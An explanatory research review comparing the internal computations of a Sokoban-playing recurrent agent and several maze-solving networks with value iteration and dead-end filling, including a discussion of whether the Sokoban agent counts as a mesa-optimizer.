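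The rewards in Sokoban don't help separate these possibilities either. Every target is worth the same and every step has the same penalty, so the agent never faces the choice in the two-goal test between a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. therefore examined the hidden state directly and found plans in it for where the boxes will move.

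## How closely does the Sokoban agent's computation match value iteration?

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent, a DRC(3,3), stores its plan in path channels, each active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Plan-extension kernels lengthen the plan one square at a time. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) argues that the strength of these activations acts as a value function. Most parts of a Bellman backup have a counterpart in the agent, but the numbers it passes between squares don't behave like discounted rewards.

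### The two updates side by side

When every move succeeds, the two lines of value iteration combine into a single update for action values:

$$Q_{n+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_n(s_a, a')$$

Here $s_a$ is the square that action $a$ leads to. The agent's update is harder to write down, because three layers with different weights each multiply several sums together in their gates. Without the gates, the mechanisms that Taufeeque and colleagues describe amount roughly to

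$$p_a(s) \leftarrow g\Big(w_0\,p_a(s) + w_1\,p_a(s_a) + w_2\,p_a(s_{-a}) + T_a(s) - w_3\sum_{a'\neq a} p_{a'}(s) + e_a(s)\Big)$$

where $p_a(s)$ is the activation of the path channel for direction $a$ at square $s$, and $s_{-a}$ is the square behind. $T_a(s)$ collects contributions from neighbouring squares where the route turns, and $e_a(s)$ comes from the image and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The function $g$ keeps the result within limits.

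| Value iteration network | Sokoban agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Q channels | 20 box channels and 10 agent channels, several per direction | Path channels mark moves on planned routes |
| Kernel weight on the cell ahead | Plan-extension kernels | The agent also has weight on the cell behind |
| Maximum over channels | Directions inhibit each other | The winner suppresses the losers |
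| Penalty at walls | Negative activation at walls | The negative signal spreads along the route |
| Reward at the goal | Activation near targets and boxes | Plans start at both ends |
| Discount or step penalty | No clear counterpart | A longer route can have the stronger activation |

Path channels and Q channels both assign a number to each direction at each square. A Q channel scores a move at every square, including squares far from the best route, so an agent placed anywhere could use it. A path channel mainly marks the moves in the agent's current plan, along with alternative routes that haven't yet been ruled out.

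Path channels also record the order of moves, which a VIN's Q channels can't do. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down. The agent has long-term channels for moves further in the future and short-term channels for moves that come sooner. It stores the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. Value iteration could represent this order only if the state included the boxes' positions. The agent instead plans for each box separately, so its computation is closer to solving several one-box problems than to running value iteration on the whole puzzle.

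Like a VIN's transition kernels, some of the agent's kernels have their weight on the square ahead, which extends a route backwards from a target. The agent also has kernels with the opposite shift, which extend a route forwards from a box and which a Bellman backup does not need.

The agent also differs from value iteration in how it treats turns. In the formula for $Q_{n+1}$, the maximum runs over all the moves available at the next square, so continuing straight and turning count equally. The agent's kernels for continuing straight have larger weights than those for turning, and its routes tend to turn only when the straight extension stops. This preference has some basis in the game, because after pushing a box down, the agent is above it and needs at least two steps to get beside it before it can push sideways.

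In the agent, short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square (winner-takes-all), whereas the maximum in value iteration leaves the lower scores unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

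Two equally good moves can stay tied forever in value iteration, which is harmless because either move is optimal. The agent has more need to break ties because its plan is spread over many squares, and pieces of two routes could otherwise combine into a plan that makes no sense.

In a VIN, a wall penalty lowers the score of the move into the wall. The cell in front of the wall usually has a better move, so taking the maximum over moves discards the penalty before it can spread further. In the Sokoban agent, however, a negative activation at a wall spreads back along the route that led there.

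Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a level 20 squares wide. A route growing backwards from a target came to a junction, continued straight, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activation from that second wall then weakened the branch back to the junction. The other direction, which the first branch had suppressed, then took over and led to the solution. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the agent planned a route straight through it.

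They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, in cases where a planned move had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activations in those channels have other uses, such as the competition between directions.

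This retreat from a failed branch is evidence that the agent is not running ordinary value iteration. On a fixed map with non-negative rewards and values that start at zero, value iteration never lowers a value. It also follows every branch at once, so it never commits to one branch and then abandons it.

### Plans that grow from both ends

If a box has to be pushed six squares along a corridor to a target, value iteration takes six sweeps to carry information about the target to the box's square. A route that grows from both ends by one square per update would connect after three updates.

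Before the two halves of the route meet, the half that starts at the box only marks squares that the box could reach. It contains no information from the target, so it can't be a value in the usual sense, which describes the reward ahead. After the halves connect, activation from each end strengthens or weakens activation from the other, so the numbers along the route depend on the squares behind as well as those ahead.

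The agent is also more selective than value iteration, which spreads values through every open cell. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets when these are at most 10 to 15 squares apart, but they don't know how the agent does this.

### Is there a discount?

Taufeeque and colleagues state that the values in the path channels don't capture plan length at all. But they also observe that on levels much larger than those in training, activations fade as a route gets longer, which a discount would also produce.

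They found that the fading limits how far the agent can plan. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15, and a version of the junction level 40 squares wide. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. A VIN could fail similarly. Multiplying a discount of 0.9 by 1.2 gives 1.08, which could make the values grow without limit.

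The fading is therefore like a discount in that repeated multiplication weakens the signal. But for it to work as a discount, the agent would also have to prefer the route with less fading because that route is shorter. The two-route experiment described below is evidence against this.

The agent may calculate the length of a plan elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues think the agent probably estimates the reward still to come by counting the active squares in the path channels. This estimate matters only in training. The count would let the network estimate the total step penalty, but only after it has formed a plan.

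### The case for calling the activations values

Taufeeque and colleagues use "value function" for one of four components of a search algorithm. The other three represent states, determine which states can follow each other, and select what to explore next. The value function determines which plan is chosen at the end. In A* it is the length of the path, and in the chess program Stockfish it is a learned evaluation of positions.

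The Sokoban agent's path activations accumulate support for a route from both of its ends, and their strength determines which direction the network keeps at a junction. Evidence that a route is blocked weakens them. Other parts of the network can also strengthen or weaken a route by adding or subtracting activation. Each square has a separate activation for each direction, so the closest match in value iteration is the action value $Q(s,a)$ rather than the state value $V(s)$.

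The interventions support this interpretation, since changing the activations or the weights between them changed which plan the agent chose. But they show only that the activations help select plans. In value iteration, $Q(s,a)$ equals the expected discounted reward, and nobody has shown that the path activations approximate that quantity. The agent could select plans just as well using numbers that only rank the alternatives.

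Taufeeque and colleagues also have reservations, calling the activations "analogous" to a value function. They point out that a plan's effective value is an equilibrium among many squares, whereas a standard search algorithm assigns it a single number. Each layer has its own version of the plan and its own values. In their ICLR slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function".

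They also report that they can't explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan it selects, even when the new plan isn't better. Value iteration on a map of cells wouldn't react to the agent's position in this way. In Sokoban, a small move can matter because the agent has to get behind a box to push it, but that wouldn't explain a switch to a worse plan.

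One of the researchers' experiments makes it less likely that a proper value map is hidden outside the path channels. They replaced the contents of the 37 channels outside the plan with what the network would compute from the previous image alone, which removed anything those channels had carried over from earlier moves. The solve rate dropped by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% when they did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels. If the agent builds up a value map over several moves, most of it must therefore be in the path channels. The experiment doesn't rule out a small map that the agent recomputes before every move.

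### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the agent compares route lengths, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They then wrote part of each route into the agent's hidden state and let the network complete both.

| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route chosen |
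|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

Value iteration would choose the 7-square route in both cases. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the target, that route has a value of $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, and the longer one $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28. The unfinished routes would make no difference once the values had converged.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent chooses the route that connects to the target first. This fits the second row of the table, where the shorter route had fewer squares left to fill. In the first row, both routes reached the target, and the agent chose the longer one because its activation was stronger when it arrived. The rule therefore needs to add that when neither route connects first, the agent chooses the one with the stronger activation. The researchers attribute the extra strength to the kernels that extend a route in a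 straight line, so the route's shape may have decided the choice rather than its length.

In ordinary play, both routes start from nothing and grow by at most one square per layer update, so the shorter one usually connects first. The agent can therefore prefer short routes without measuring their length.

The experiment used one level and hidden states that the agent might never produce by itself. It shows that the network can settle on the longer route, but not how often anything similar happens in normal play.

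Bush and colleagues also made a Sokoban agent push a box along the longer of two routes. They added a vector meaning "no box will be pushed from here" to squares on the short route at every step, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. This worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of trials, depending on the layer. The result is good evidence that the plan controls the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show which of the two selection rules the agent uses. Marking the short route as unused is much like blocking it, and an agent using value iteration would also take the long route in that case.

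### Six squares or ten?

Routes with unequal penalties would give a cleaner test. Suppose a box can reach its target by a route of 6 squares or one of 10.

| Penalty per square | Total for 6 squares | Total for 10 squares | Value iteration chooses | First to connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on both routes | 6 | 10 | 6 squares | 6 squares |
| 3 on the short route, 1 on the long route | 18 | 10 | 10 squares | 6 squares |

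Suppose value iteration has no discount and starts with the target at 0 and all other squares at a very low value, so that only complete routes count. In the second case, the short route gives the box's square a value of −18 in the sixth sweep. The long route raises it to −10 in the tenth, which changes the preferred move. If routes instead grow from both ends at one square per update, the short one connects after three updates and the long one after five, whatever the penalties. The first-to-connect rule therefore chooses the short route in both cases.

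Varying the penalty would make the test more precise. If each square on the long route has a penalty of 1, value iteration should switch routes when the penalty per square on the short route rises above 10/6, or about 1.67. An agent that uses the first-to-connect rule shouldn't switch at any penalty.

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, whatever the square, so it never needed to distinguish between squares this way. Failing the test would show only that it hadn't learned to. Retraining it on levels with muddy squares wouldn't settle the matter either, because routes might then grow more slowly through mud. If each muddy square took three updates, the short route would need nine updates to connect and the long one would still need five. The agent could then choose correctly by taking the first route to connect, without adding up any penalties.

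Routes with different numbers of turns offer a test that needs no new kind of square. A staircase route of six pushes with five turns takes at least 16 steps, because the agent has to walk around the box at each turn. A route of ten pushes to the same target with only two turns can take 14. The ordinary step penalty therefore favours the route with more pushes. If the agent chose that route, it could be because it compared total penalties or because its kernels for turns are weaker. A researcher would have to vary the numbers of turns and pushes separately to find out which.

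### How much of the resemblance comes from the architecture?

The agent's architecture made some of its similarities to a VIN almost inevitable. Apart from the pooled signal, a ConvLSTM can move information only between neighbouring squares, using the off-centre weights of its shared kernels. A network that had learned flood fill or dead-end filling would do the same, so local propagation and off-centre weights are poor evidence that the agent learned something like value iteration.

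The architecture doesn't determine what the agent passes between squares. Training produced directions of travel. The architecture doesn't require competition between those directions either. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this competition through training with the index

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

where "self" is the average weight from the box channels for one direction to channels for the same direction, and "cross" is the average weight to channels for other directions. The index was about −1 early in training, so directions tended to reinforce each other rather than themselves. It reached +1 after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total.

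The index may make the change look more abrupt than it was. It equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, even if both are tiny, and the weights kept growing long after the change. Still, their signs reversed while the architecture stayed the same, so the competition must have come from training.

Path channels and plan-extension kernels also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, and most of the networks had the same pattern of competition. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke. The objection about architecture still stands, because all the networks were DRC(3,3) agents.

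Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet agent too. A ResNet has no recurrent memory, so planning in Sokoban doesn't seem to depend on a ConvLSTM. But a ResNet also uses convolutions, so the result doesn't show what a network without them would learn. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer or an LSTM without a grid might learn a different algorithm.

FAR AI, the research organization behind Taufeeque and colleagues' work, also ran a maze experiment. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent convolutional network that appeared to use dead-end filling. That conclusion is based on the network's outputs, without any interventions. If it is right, networks with local kernels and repeated updates can learn quite different algorithms, and which one they learn depends on the task and the training.

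The objection therefore doesn't undermine the findings about the direction channels, the competition between them or the retreat from blocked routes. The direction channels loosely resemble Q channels, and the competition between them loosely resembles the maximum. The retreat differs from value iteration, as does growth from both ends, which the architecture permits but doesn't require.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

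Hubinger and colleagues count a learned system as a mesa-optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, citing its planning process and learned value function. They contrast it with transformers from earlier work that seem to solve a regression problem internally, which they consider hardly agentic. They also see a harmless mismatch between the agent's objective and its training, because the reward included a penalty for every step but the path activations don't measure plan length.

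The agent clearly meets one part of the definition, because it learned its planning procedure through reinforcement learning rather than having one built in. The evidence that it searches is also fairly strong, since it holds competing routes, extends them, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues describe search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The agent fits this description less neatly than A* does, because directions compete at individual squares and no part of the network is known to compare the scores of complete plans.

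The hardest part to establish is the explicit objective. There are three candidates:

- **The path activations** select plans, but they also make up the plans. If a plan's score is just the strength with which the network represents it, the objective is hard to separate from the search.
- **The channels that mark targets** represent where boxes should go. They don't score a plan, although they help to start and stop routes.
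- **The estimate of future reward** is the closest to an objective in the ordinary sense, but the trained agent doesn't use it to choose between plans.

The preference for short routes illustrates the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute it entirely to the kernels that extend plans. If they are right, it is a by-product of how the search runs, much as the bottle cap holds water because of its shape. The agent could still have a simpler explicit objective, such as getting every box to a target, since the definition doesn't require a mesa-optimizer's objective to match its training reward.

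When the team announced its copy of the DRC agent in 2024, a reader asked whether extra thinking time might just allow more elaborate feature extraction, as in a deeper network without recurrence. If so, the agent would do no internal search and wouldn't be a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The later experiments on competition and backtracking are good evidence against this, because they show the network dropping one route and developing another. They don't settle whether the network has an explicit objective.

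People also disagree about how much the label "optimizer" should imply, a dispute that began over the transformers. Some critics argue that many of the worries about optimizers, such as that they will seek power, apply only to systems that evaluate the real-world consequences of their outputs. Defenders of the broader usage reply that the definition requires only search and an objective, and that even gradient descent wouldn't count as an optimizer under the narrower standard. The Sokoban agent does consider consequences when it plans, but only what happens to boxes on a small board.

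The broader usage also covers very simple systems. The FAR AI post describes its dead-end-filling network as technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points in a maze. The post adds that the network's narrow range of goals makes it a poor model for more capable mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would be enough to give a system coherent objectives, but noted that it might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

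A VIN suggests a way to test for an explicit objective. Its reward map is separate from its planning loop, so a researcher can move the highest reward to another cell, and a well-trained network should plan a route there. In the Sokoban agent, the researcher could write a false target into the target channels and remove the real one. Every layer also receives target positions from the image, so the researcher would have to change that input too. If the agent then planned a sensible route to the empty square and pushed a box there, its search would be using a goal that a researcher can change independently. If the agent could not form a sensible plan, the goal would probably be too mixed in with the search to count as an explicit objective.

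## Do other freely trained maze solvers learn the same computation?

The evidence about Sokoban comes from agents that learned from rewards, and most of it comes from a single architecture. Researchers have also trained quite different networks to solve mazes. The best-studied of these appears to fill dead ends instead of computing values. For most of the others, researchers have measured how many mazes the network solves but not what it computes.

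### Deep thinking networks

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network trained on small mazes could solve larger ones by running for longer, an ability they call logical extrapolation. Their "deep thinking" network has a convolutional encoder, a block of four convolutional layers that repeats with the same weights, and a short output network. It has no LSTM gates, no maximum over actions and no value map.

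The training set had 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares, counting the walls between cells. Every maze had exactly one route between any two places. The network had to label each square as on or off the path from start to goal, and a solution counted as correct only if every label was right. Every square off the path had the same label, however far it was from the goal.

After training with 20 iterations, the network solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes. Running it for five more iterations, without further training, raised this to over 70%. In one example, the output after four iterations showed two routes leaving the start. By the seventh iteration only the correct route was left, but by the ninth a few squares had changed to wrong labels.

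Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this kind of deterioration "overthinking" and make two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the maze image back into the network at every iteration. The second, progressive loss, runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to finish the solution within a further random number of iterations. The network therefore can't rely on a step that works only at, say, the fifth iteration.

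With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. A network with both changes solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, using 2,000 iterations, and 20 of its 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

After 50 iterations, when the network had solved a 13×13 maze, Bansal and colleagues replaced its hidden state with zeros, and it solved the maze again. When they swapped in the hidden state from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze in the image. When they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, it corrected the path within a few iterations.

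Value iteration would pass all these tests, because it converges from any starting values. The simplest form of dead-end filling would fail the swap test, because it never reopens a closed square and squares closed in the other maze would stay closed. The network must therefore keep checking its hidden state against the image, but many algorithms could do that.

### The evidence for dead-end filling

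The FAR AI post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a retrained copy of the network by Bansal and colleagues. Its author plotted 40 iterations of output on one 33×33 maze and inferred a rule from the pictures. Under this rule, dead ends start out negative, the start and goal start out positive, and both signals spread along the corridors. A junction fills only after all but one of its branches have filled. It turns negative if those branches are all negative and positive if one of them is positive. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* also reports that a recurrent convolutional network seems to discard dead ends.

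One maze isn't much evidence, and in mazes with a single route, every correct algorithm produces the same final answer. Mazes with loops are more informative. Suppose a side corridor leads off the route to a small loop. Value iteration would leave both out because no shortest path enters the corridor, but dead-end filling would keep them because every square in them has at least two open neighbours.

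Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran this kind of test on a trained network from Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net. They added loops to mazes by removing walls at random, then compared DT-Net's output with a dead-end-filling program's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including many where both were wrong. DT-Net left loops in its answers, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help.

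This is strong evidence against value iteration in DT-Net, because a network that compared route lengths should have dropped the longer side of a loop. But dead-end filling doesn't explain all of DT-Net's behaviour either. In its training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues moved the start to places with several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Moving the start this way makes no difference to dead-end filling in a maze without loops.

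| Maze | Value iteration | Dead-end filling | DT-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route, start at a dead end | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Several routes because of loops | Finds a shortest path | Leaves loops in the answer | Leaves loops in the answer |
| One route, start with several open neighbours | Correct | Correct | Often wrong |

The network may have learned a shortcut. In training, the start had only one open neighbour, which was always on the route, so the network could mark that square without checking where it led. With several open neighbours, the same shortcut would also mark wrong branches. This would be consistent with the drop in accuracy as the number of open neighbours increased. But Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors, and some answers were missing large parts of the correct path, which the shortcut wouldn't explain.

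The algorithms also differ in how many iterations they need. Dead-end filling takes as many rounds as the longest side branch has squares, however long the route is. In a maze with a 100-step route and side branches of at most five squares, it would finish after five rounds. Value iteration would need 100 sweeps for information about the goal to reach the start, and the network would still have to mark the path afterward. If DT-Net solved such mazes in far fewer iterations than mazes with equally long routes but longer branches, that would support dead-end filling without the need to test mazes with loops.

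### Where extrapolation fails

DT-Net extrapolated very well when only the size of the maze changed. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all of Knutson and colleagues' test mazes, up to 99×99, that had one route and a dead-end start. When the start had several open neighbours, extra iterations didn't remove the errors, and the failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes got larger. Success on larger mazes is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a generally correct algorithm.

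Knutson and colleagues ran the same tests on PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues published in 2022. PI-Net is an implicit network, which computes its answer from a fixed point of its hidden state. Both networks have about 780,000 weights and learned from the same 9×9 mazes.

PI-Net handled the new starting positions better, with 94% accuracy on 9×9 mazes, but it did worse on mazes larger than 59×59. On mazes with loops, its answers often looked like those of dead-end filling with some pieces missing. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it may have learned a less accurate version of the same method. The evidence is weaker than for DT-Net because exact matches to dead-end filling were rare.

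### Do the hidden states settle?

Bansal and colleagues thought their networks converged to a fixed point, because the hidden state changed less with each iteration. Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net on 100 mazes of each size, running it for 3,000 iterations and examining the next 400. The hidden state had settled to a fixed point in 15 of the 9×9 mazes and in none of the larger ones. It usually alternated between two states, as it did in 79 of the 9×9 mazes and all 100 of the 39×39 mazes. Sometimes it moved between two loops of states.

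Whether the hidden state settled made no difference to accuracy. DT-Net's answers were correct even when its hidden state kept changing, while PI-Net's hidden state always settled but the network got some large mazes wrong. A later design in *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) guarantees that the hidden state settles by limiting how strongly each update can amplify differences between hidden states.

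With a discount of 0.9, exact value iteration would have stopped changing long before 3,000 sweeps, so DT-Net's hidden state as a whole can't be a value map. Some of its channels could still hold a stable value map while others alternate. A researcher could look for one by training a value probe on even-numbered iterations and testing it on odd-numbered ones.

### A maze agent without recurrence

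Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a convolutional agent with no memory, so it processes the maze image afresh before each move. It had learned by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

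Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the agent went by changing the activations in these channels. This resembles the false-target test suggested earlier for the Sokoban agent and is good evidence that the network represents a goal location that researchers can change.

The eleven channels are closer to a VIN's reward map than to its value map. If the network also had a value map, moving the cheese should change activations in cells all along the corridors, in proportion to the length of the route. Finding the goal channels doesn't show how the network chooses a route. The agent could use a full map, a path from its current position, or rules of thumb about nearby walls.

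Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net's failures on loops may be another case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns an objective that fits its training data but isn't the intended one. DT-Net's designers wanted it to find shortest paths, but it may have learned to remove dead ends, which gives the same solutions on the training mazes.

### Agents that have to remember the maze

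DT-Net and the cheese agent receive an image of the whole maze. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) trained an agent that sees only the 3×3 squares around it in 10×10 mazes. The agent has a GRU, a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and its hidden state isn't laid out as a grid. Training combined evolution with reinforcement learning, and the only training signal was a sparse reward.

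Each time the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it has seen to find a shorter route. It reached the goal 96% of the time on 10,000 new mazes. The agent can't run value iteration on the true maze at first, because it hasn't seen most of the walls. It could run it only on a remembered map, which it would have to build while exploring.

Li and Liu turned each path into a small image and looked for weighted sums of hidden units that correlated with weighted sums of the image's pixels. The ten strongest pairs all had correlations above 0.8. Disturbing the hidden dimensions in these pairs doubled the length of the agent's paths and halved its success rate.

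The agent's hidden state therefore contains information related to the shape of its path, and the disturbance suggests that this information matters for navigation. But a path image doesn't show the value of places the agent didn't visit. The GRU typically has 128 hidden units, so it could in principle store one value for each of the 100 squares, but it could also store a sequence of moves.

In a follow-up study, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of recurrent agent on partly visible mazes and video games. After a few attempts at the same task, the agents' hidden states settled into a cycle that repeated with each attempt. When the researchers disturbed an agent's position or hidden state, the hidden state soon returned to the cycle. Networks with random weights didn't show this stability.

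Li and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to the resets, which repeatedly expose an agent to the same sequence of observations. DT-Net's alternation has a different cause, because its input never changes. The stable cycles suggest that the agents have settled on a route, but such cycles would likely appear whether or not the agents used a value map to find it.

A more direct test would be to let an agent explore a maze until it repeats one route, then place it in a familiar square off that route. An agent with a value map could take a shortest path from there as soon as it recognized the square, while one that had stored only the route would first have to find its way back to that route.

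### Recursive solvers from 2025 and 2026

Recent maze solvers apply a small network many times and avoid backpropagating through the whole computation. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), the network is a graph whose nodes exchange messages with their neighbours. In the main module, each node processes its incoming messages separately, adds up the results and uses the sum to update a GRU memory. Nodes of the same type share weights. As in the GPPN, the update contains no maximum over actions.

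Training compares the network's answer at each node with the correct one, then runs the network further from the same hidden state and compares again. Gradients flow back only through the last part of the computation. The table gives accuracy on the Maze-Unique benchmark.

| Network | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Message passing, with noise added to the hidden state | 99.9% ± 0.1 |
| Message passing, best of 64 noisy attempts | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
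| Recursive transformer | 18.6% ± 3.2 |
| Recursive transformer, graph version | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
| Earlier recurrent message-passing network | 5.8% ± 2.7 |

All the networks had about 32,000 weights. The two transformer results suggest that giving a small network the graph helps it a great deal. The earlier message-passing network had the same graph and still did badly, so training matters too. None of these scores measures what the messages contain.

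Salvatori and colleagues also found that cutting off the gradient does more damage when information needs more rounds to cross the graph. This is indirect evidence that the networks rely on passing information from node to node over many rounds. However, that information could just as well be distances or dead-end signals as values, and the graph makes some form of propagation necessary anyway.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) studies recursive networks whose hidden states move towards stable solutions, called attractors. On Maze-Unique, larger versions came so close to a perfect score that extra computation made little visible difference. The researchers therefore cut the network from two layers to one and from 512 hidden dimensions to 128, which made it depend more on repeated refinement. So a network's reliance on iteration can vary with its size, even on the same mazes. Finding an attractor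 is also not enough to identify which computation a network learned, because value iteration and dead-end filling both settle into a stable state.

In *Solve the Loop* (2026), a network with 27 million weights trained on about 1,000 examples solved 93.1% of another benchmark, Maze-Hard. Its first stage proposes an answer, and a second stage refines that answer until it stops changing. In the paper's language models, the first stage's answers improved during training until the second stage barely changed them. If the same happened on mazes, a researcher who recorded only the second stage would see no wave of values, even if the first stage had computed those values.

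### What would push a network towards a full value map?

DT-Net had to mark the path through mazes that had only one, so it never needed to compare routes. The FAR AI post similarly points out that finding the shortest path in such a maze is the same as finding any path. A plausible hypothesis is that networks learn little more than their training requires, and learn a full value map only when the task requires one.

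The table lists the least information that would be enough for each kind of training task.

| Training task | Enough to solve it |
|---|---|
| Mark the path, one route per maze | Whether each square is on the route |
| Give the correct move in every cell, one route per maze | Which neighbour leads to the goal |
| Give the correct move in every cell, mazes with loops | Which neighbour is fewest steps from the goal |
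| The same, with unequal step penalties | Which neighbour has the lowest total penalty to the goal |
| The same, with random transitions | Which move has the highest expected value |

The GPPN was supervised in every cell, so it had to give a direction even far from the main route. On mazes with one route, a version of dead-end filling could still provide all these directions. Suppose the network closes every dead end except the goal. When a cell closes, it has exactly one open neighbour, which is the next step towards the goal. If each cell stores this direction, the network has a correct move for every cell without using values or distances.

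This method would fail on mazes with loops, because the cells in a loop never become dead ends. The network would then have to compare distances, but breadth-first flooding would be enough for the third task in the table.

The Sokoban agent's path channels fit the hypothesis, since the agent learned from rewards and needed a good plan only from its current position. The GPPN is a more promising place to look for a full map, because many of its training mazes had loops, but it can't count as evidence until someone analyzes its hidden states.

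In the closest experiment to a controlled test, Knutson and colleagues retrained DT-Net's architecture on 9×9 mazes with different numbers of loops. Removing each wall with a probability of 1% made the network much more accurate on a range of test mazes. A 9×9 maze has 16 removable walls between its cells, so only about 15% of the training mazes would have contained a loop.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the loops may have made the network learn a different kind of algorithm, but they couldn't identify one. The retrained networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes. An implicit network trained on the same mazes generalized about as well as the recurrent one, so the variety of training mazes seemed to matter more than the architecture. This supports the idea that training mazes influence what a network learns, but not the more specific claim that loops produce value maps.

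The experiment also trained every network to mark a path, so it didn't vary the supervision. A fuller test would train the same architecture under four conditions, pairing each type of target (a marked path or a correct move for every cell) with mazes that have loops and mazes that don't. Researchers could then probe cells far from the marked path for their distance to the goal, and change those activations to see whether the network uses them. If the hypothesis is right, networks trained to give a move for every cell should have usable information throughout the maze, and only those also trained on mazes with loops should compare distances. The two-goal test would show whether they had learned values or only distances.
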